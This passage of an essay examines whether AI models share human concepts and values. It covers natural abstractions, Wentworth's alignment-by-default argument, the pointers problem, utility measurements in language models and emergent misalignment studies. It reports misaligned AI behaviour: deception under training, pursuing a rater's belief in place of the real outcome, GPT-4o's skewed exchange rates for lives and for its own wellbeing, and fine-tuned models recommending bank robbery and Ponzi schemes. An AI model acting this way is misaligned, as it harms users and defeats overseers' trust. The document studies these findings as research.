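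Both reasons are sensible, and the first probably applies to language models during training. A network can't store every sentence about dogs, so it benefits from learning what dogs are generally like. But limited memory can't fully explain why people think in terms of natural latents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that the general properties of dogs include a typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and hardly anyone knows anything about it. According to the essay, it is an open question why it helps to organise thoughts around a variable whose value is mostly unknown.

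A system can also have access to a redundant variable and make little use of it. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant variable is a bicycle's colour, which you can tell from almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle. Gemini was shown photographs in Du and colleagues' experiment, but colour seems to have influenced its choices less than people's, though it may still represent colour internally.

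### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's research in 2023. They thought abstraction was an important topic for AI safety, and they wrote out full proofs of two of his earlier results. They mostly objected that those results fell short of establishing the hypothesis.

They argued that the mathematics doesn't account for how a system encodes its information. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Likewise, two systems could share a concept in the mathematical sense even if translating between them were too difficult to be practical. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had become his main focus. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve the objection, because it shows that a translation exists but sets no bound on how hard it is to compute. A developer who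 wants to find the concept of a promise inside a network needs a translation that is practical to compute.

The critics also showed that redundancy depends on how somebody divides up the world. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours descriptions in terms of separate places, and that this should be enough for different learners to converge. The critics doubted this because physicists routinely use midpoints and distances. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some way to divide their observations, but for a person and a language model, that agreement would need explaining.

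Since the critique, Wentworth has made the clearest progress on a third objection. His earlier theorems were about information that survives at infinite distance, but concepts can be useful without reaching that far. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and the 2025 bound works for finite observations such as two batches of 100 flips.

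Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that Wentworth had called the existence of compact summaries practically proven, although his theorems didn't show that the summaries had to be compact. He conceded that he had overstated the result.

Their most important complaint was the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis an empirical claim, but more than three years after the work began, no one had run a major test of it. He replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He added that, for the details he was still unsure of, it is hard to know what an experiment is measuring. That is a reasonable way to choose research projects, but it gives other people little reason to believe the hypothesis.

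The research programme is also small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI-safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. It also lists more theoretical work, such as Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*.

A later essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, disputes the claim that a wide variety of systems should converge on the same abstractions. The question is hard to settle because the hypothesis doesn't specify which systems it covers, so a defender can call any system with different concepts an exception.

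### Natural concepts or inherited ones?

The match between language models and the brain is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, but we would expect the same match if the models had inherited their categories from human text. The match therefore barely helps us decide between the two explanations. To distinguish them, researchers need to study learners that had no human categories to copy.

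AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, provides some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and researchers later found human chess concepts inside it. It can't have inherited those concepts from people, so this finding supports the hypothesis better than any brain scan of someone listening to a story. However, the rules and aim of chess are the same for every player, which leaves less room for different concepts than ordinary life does. A search for human concepts can also miss any that people don't have.

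Image networks predict activity in the macaque visual cortex quite well. Macaques don't have human language, so it can't have shaped the brain activity that the networks predict. But the networks learned from photographs that people took, and macaques are our evolutionary relatives, so the match may not extend to very different learners.

Simulations would give a cleaner test, and Wentworth proposed one in his original plan. In a simulated box of balls that bounce without losing energy, for example, each ball's path soon becomes unpredictable, but the total energy stays the same. Researchers could train several kinds of network to predict late states of the box from early ones, then check whether their activations represent the total energy. If very different networks all represented it, that would support convergence. Changing a network's internal value for energy and watching its predictions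 would show whether it also uses the concept.

Another test would change the human categories but not the facts. Researchers could rewrite a large collection of text so that it always calls whales fish but still describes them as breathing air and feeding milk to their calves. If a network trained on this text grouped whales with sharks, that would suggest it takes its categories from the words people use. If it kept whales closer to cows, the facts would seem to matter more. This test is only partial, because people also chose which facts to write down.

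Social concepts need their own tests. Researchers could train artificial agents without human data in a world where they gain by cooperating over time, and see whether they develop something like promising. A second network could then learn to predict those agents' behavior. If the hypothesis covers promises, that network should learn to distinguish an agent's commitments from its forecasts without anyone labelling them.

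Concepts like these, though, can be both natural and inherited. People act on promises, so knowing who has promised what helps predict what people will do. An alien studying human behaviour would probably need the concept of a promise, even if nothing in physics favours it. This is a good reason to expect the concept in a language model, which has to predict what people write, but much less reason to expect it in a system that learns only to predict how proteins fold.

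## Would shared concepts give an AI human values?

A network that learns to predict what people write probably has to represent what a promise is and how people judge those who break one. If it represents human values for the same reason, developers might only have to get the network to act on those values, rather than build them from scratch.

### The case for alignment by default

Wentworth set out this argument in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, starting with the extreme case of a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it would contain their values in some sense. But nobody could find the values among the molecules, let alone give them to another system as a goal. Prediction alone doesn't provide what Wentworth calls the embedding, a specification of where in the model the values are.

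Real networks seem to do better than the simulation, since some have a single neuron, or a single direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, so a network with limited capacity benefits from representing it compactly. He expects the same for "human", and thinks people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

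To make the network act on those values, developers train it further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. The ratings are only a proxy, because a rater may approve of a confident answer that is wrong. Wentworth hopes the network will predict the ratings by using the model of human values it already has, because that is easier than learning how the raters really behave.

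This works only within a certain range of data quality. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the network's model of human values would predict 90% of the raters' verdicts, and a model of the raters' actual habits would predict 95%. With the kind of penalty used in next-token training, the average penalty per verdict is 0.325 for the first and 0.199 for the second, if each model's confidence matches its accuracy. If learning the raters' habits adds the equivalent of 1,000 units of penalty, the better predictions make up for it after about 7,900 verdicts. With more data than that, the network does better by learning what the raters will approve. With very little or very noisy data, the network gets no evidence that human values are relevant at all. Wentworth says the workable range may not exist.

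He estimated a 10% to 20% chance that this second step would succeed if the first did, and put the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected most training objectives to fail, so developers would have to find a good one by trial and error before anything irreversible happened. He thought the most likely failure was deception, in the broad sense that developers keep whichever systems appear to do what people want.

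Wentworth's essay has an optimistic title, but he gives its scenario odds of about one in ten. He has since narrowed the first claim. In later comments he says that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and that he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. He admits that the essay explained this distinction badly. If the narrower claim is right, a network would learn the concepts of a friend, a promise and a betrayal, but not necessarily how much each of them matters.

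### Would enough text reveal what people value?

A natural latent has to be recoverable from separate parts of the data. Whether values meet that condition depends on whose values they are.

One person's behaviour reveals too little about their values. In *The Pointers Problem*, another of his essays, Wentworth gives the example of people he will never meet. He cares whether they are happy, but nothing he does affects them, so no record of his choices could show that he cares. An AI therefore has to predict the rest of a person's values from the limited sample that their actions show, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Language models have an advantage because people also write about what they care about, including the happiness of strangers. People may describe themselves too favourably, but their writing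 covers far more than their choices do.

A large population looks more promising. Any few thousand of its members would probably reveal roughly how opinion on assisted dying divides, so the spread of opinion could be an approximate natural latent. But a system can't pursue that spread as a goal. Somebody still has to decide whether the system should follow the majority, compromise or leave each person to choose, and people disagree about that too.

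A separate worry is that an AI could miss rare details of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human value has several dimensions and that losing one could make the future worthless. In his best-known example, a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't get bored might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether any friend got help.

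A large enough sample of text will usually contain any detail that people write about at all. Suppose one document in 10,000 shows a particular detail of what people value. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 90% chance of missing it, but a sample of 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Boredom is much more common than that in human writing. Choices that nobody has faced, such as what people would owe to a copy of themselves, are harder. Text may not contain an answer to these because people have no settled view.

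But Yudkowsky's argument was about the goals a system acts on, and a network can represent boredom in detail without having an aversion to repetition. The fragility of human values therefore matters mostly for Wentworth's second step. If training turns the network's existing representation of human values into its goal, that goal should include boredom along with the other values. If training instead builds a goal from whatever the raters rewarded, the goal could easily leave something out.

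The argument also implies that if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, the differences between people might be enough as well. Yet few people believe that a future shaped by their neighbour's values would contain nothing of worth. A defender can fairly answer that neighbours give different weight to the same values, while a faulty AI might lack one entirely. But then the danger depends on the kind of error, and we can't infer from the complexity of human values which errors training will produce.

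### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* explains why it is hard even to say what an AI should learn. People's values are about things in their picture of the world, such as trees, friends and promises, which they infer from what they see and hear. They want the things themselves, but an AI that learns from their judgements may give them only the appearance of them.

In Wentworth's example, an AI shows somebody pictures from different possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide in a country that the news hardly covers. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as highly as the others. If they notice mass graves in another world's news broadcasts and rank that world low, the AI may learn that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

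Some of the things people care about may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses that person's model of the world, but a better model won't contain ghosts. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another system's model of it, corresponds to the things in a person's model.

Shared concepts help with this part, and the theorem about natural latents guarantees roughly the correspondence that is needed, under its conditions.

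But a humanlike network has many concepts, and a developer still has to get it to pursue the right one. Suppose an assistant has promised to file a customer's tax return, and the customer rates it after receiving a confirmation message. The ratings fit two targets equally well, that the return has been filed and that the customer believes it has. Both are ordinary human concepts that any network good at predicting people will need. The more humanlike the network's concepts are, the more certain it is to have the wrong target as well as the right one. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up essay, likewise finds that the "extra problem" of telling the AI to do what people would want remains after the others.

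### Representing a value and pursuing it

In the online discussion of Li and colleagues' 2023 brain study, one participant expected brain-like representations to narrow the range of values an AI might have. The participant answered the objection that an AI can represent a value without pursuing it by arguing that the AI's values would still not be random, or at least that not every possibility would be equally likely.

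Both sides make a correct but limited point. A system built from human text is surely more likely to end up with recognisably human aims than one drawn at random from all possible systems. But those aims include revenge, domination and fraud, which human text describes in great detail. A third participant made the related point that the same features allow many different ways of acting in the same world.

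The optimist's best reply is the practical, testable claim that shared concepts may make a system much easier to teach, even if they don't make it good.

### Do humanlike similarities help a learner acquire values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied this question using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Half of their 400 participants rated how similar pairs of actions were. The other half each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. Each score is the average of 20 people's ratings.

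The experiment used a simple algorithm that received a fixed table of similarities between the actions and had to learn their scores from feedback. The tables came from 20 language models, including older embedding models and versions of GPT. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's human score. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions during learning. Wynn and colleagues then stopped the learning and had it choose among the other 25.

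For new actions, a learner of this kind predicts the scores

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

where $y$ holds the known scores, $K$ the similarities among the known actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between known and new ones. Say it knows that stealing from a shop scores 10 and buying a coffee scores 80, and treats these two as unrelated. Now it has to judge refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. A learner that gives this action a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the coffee predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. A learner that sees mainly an everyday purchase, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, predicts 59 and may go ahead and cheat the driver.

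The algorithm did better on actions it had never tried when the model's similarities agreed more closely with people's. The table gives rank correlations across the language models for some of the ten scales.

| Scale | Agreement and average score of chosen actions | Agreement and number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 |
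| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

An action is bad if it scores below 50. Difficulty is the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suggest this is because people differ so much in what they consider difficult.

Models that agree more with people may also be better models in other ways. Two further tests reduce this concern. When the researchers gradually moved each model's table of similarities towards the human one, performance improved for every model. When they replaced the table with similarities based only on the length of each description, the algorithm chose bad actions 438 times in the second phase of the morality test, compared with 18 times with the human similarities.

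This is decent evidence that a humanlike arrangement makes human judgements easier to learn, but not that the arrangement supplies values, because all the values came from the feedback. The formula's predictions are proportional to $y$, so if the scores are centred on zero, reversing every known score reverses every prediction too. Trained on the reversed scores, a learner with perfectly humanlike similarities would learn to prefer what people condemn just as quickly, and would generalise just as well. Wynn and colleagues call humanlike representations helpful "although not sufficient".

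Their appendix also reports that nine chatbots, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, played the same game in text, and most averaged less than one immoral action. The researchers attribute this to the extensive training to conform to human preferences that the chatbots received after next-token prediction. When asked for moral ratings, chatbots with more humanlike similarities gave ratings closer to people's. However, the correlation with the squared difference between the chatbots' and people's ratings was only −0.149, which explains about 2% of the variance.

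The participants were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that moral views vary a lot between cultures and individuals, and cite Awad and colleagues' Moral Machine experiment, which measured that variation. A chatbot that agrees with the participants' average judgments could still disagree with most people in Lagos or Jakarta. The 50 actions are also fairly easy to judge. Most people anywhere would object to demanding a car from an orphanage, so a model's agreement about it is weak evidence of how the model would judge a case on which cultures differ.

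### Preferences measured in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models over and over which of two events they would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of answering "A". Then they tried to assign each event a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, that would account for the choices:

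$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an event's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Utilities fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. A model's preferences are inconsistent if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. The largest models showed this inconsistency in fewer than 1% of the triplets sampled. A simple readout also recovered the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models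 named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Larger models also had utilities that were more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues compare this to the convergence of representations, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. However, models can converge with one another without converging on human values, and some of their preferences look bad. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

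The exchange rates need careful reading. For each kind of life, the researchers fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

to the utility of saving $N$ lives. If two countries have the same $a$, the number of lives in one that equals a single life in the other is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $\Delta b$ is 0.46. The exchange rate is then ten to one. But with the variances used above, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. A model that hardly reacts to the number of lives can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a mild preference. Without GPT-4o's value of $a$, the ratio alone doesn't show how strong its preference is.

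The preferences were also only answers to questions. No lives depended on GPT-4o's choices, and it had no means of acting on them. Their consistency suggests that the model was not just copying unrelated opinions from its training text, since it would then have contradicted itself more often. But a network that predicts how one particular sort of character would answer would also be consistent, and it is disputed whether such a network has the character's values or only represents them. Testing this requires tasks in which the model can act on a preference and must give something up to do so.

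Political opinions show why it can be odd to speak of a single set of human values. On 150 proposals for American policy, most models had similar preferences, while the politicians they were compared with ranged from left to right. Another language model simulated the politicians, so the comparison depends on how accurate the simulation was. Mazeika and colleagues then trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. The result supports the modest claim that values are easier to instil in a system that already has the relevant concepts, but people still have to decide which values to instil.

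### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that it is easy to change a model's conduct without damaging what it knows. This should be hard if values came attached to concepts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little more) on 6,000 requests for programming help paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

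Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same areas didn't change this way. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer.

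To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then turned them up or down. One feature responded to toxic characters in text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

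Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adjusting single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The misaligned behavior therefore seems to come from something the network learned from people, during the same next-token training that is supposed to give it human values.

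These results can be read in two ways. One is that the network's motivation changed while its concepts stayed the same. The other is that a shared concept of harm made the change so general, because the network represented both insecure code and bank robbery as examples of harm.

The two readings fit together. The features that Wang and colleagues adjusted were already in the model before the bad training, and a couple of hundred examples were enough to undo the damage. Neither would be likely if the training had replaced the model's concepts with new ones. Giving subtly bad advice also requires quite a lot of knowledge about good advice. If the concepts stayed, they could have carried the change from one area to the next. This is the reversed learner from Wynn and colleagues' formula. A network that groups harmful acts together needs only a few examples to learn either to avoid or to commit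 all of them.

Researchers disagree about how general the change is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it spreads to questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, and that the model does not switch to an evil persona. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. More distant questions tended to get less evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its behavior afterward.

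The format of the training data had a large influence on misalignment. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Most questions in the usual tests are requests for advice or opinions, so they resemble data written as advice more than data written as code. In one model, the activation directions associated with misalignment were similar for bad medical and bad financial advice, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical, but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code, at −0.04. Suppressing the insecure-code direction in the model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

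This is evidence against a single, abstract concept of harm controlling everything the model does. Harm is still part of the explanation, because correct advice in the same format as the bad advice doesn't produce the effect. The content of the examples seems to determine whether a model's conduct gets worse, and their resemblance to a new question partly determines how far the change spreads. Another language model scored the answers for evil, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human scorers (a correlation of 0.60), so some of the finer differences may be noise.

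The argument from shared concepts to human values hardly depends on which side is right about personas. Training on a few thousand examples changed how the models tended to behave, and there is no evidence that they first had to lose the human concept of harm.

### What a brain study of values would have to measure

None of the brain-fit studies, from Schrimpf and colleagues to Ryskina and colleagues, measured values. The participants read, listened or looked at pictures, but they made no choices that would show what they cared about. The researchers also didn't test what the language models would do.

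The standard study design can't detect shared values. A language model produces the same activations for a story no matter who is in the scanner, and researchers fit a separate regression from those activations to each person's brain activity. The model could therefore predict the brain activity of a scrupulous person and a con artist equally well, though it can't share the values of both.

A study of values would have to include decisions. For example, participants could make a promise to a stranger in another room and later get the chance to break it for money. The researchers would record brain activity while participants decide and while they read about someone else's promise. The recordings during the decision would include regions outside the language network. The researchers could then look for activity that predicts whether a person will keep their word, beyond the activity that reflects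 understanding what a promise is. The participants should come from several countries, since people in different countries may well weigh a promise to a stranger differently.

The language model would need a matching task in which it has made a commitment that it can keep, but would score better on its assigned goal by breaking it. If the model's activations predicted the decision-related activity in people's brains, the researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the model became more or less likely to keep its commitment. Without that last step, the model could again be representing a value without pursuing it.

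A cheaper experiment could use existing brain recordings. Researchers could compare how well three versions of one model predict the brain activity of people listening to stories: the original, one fine-tuned on bad advice and one fine-tuned on correct advice. If the misaligned version predicted brain activity as well as the other two, that would show directly that brain fit can stay the same while conduct changes. If it did worse than the version trained on correct advice, brain fit might carry some information about motivation, and it would be worth finding out which features were responsible.
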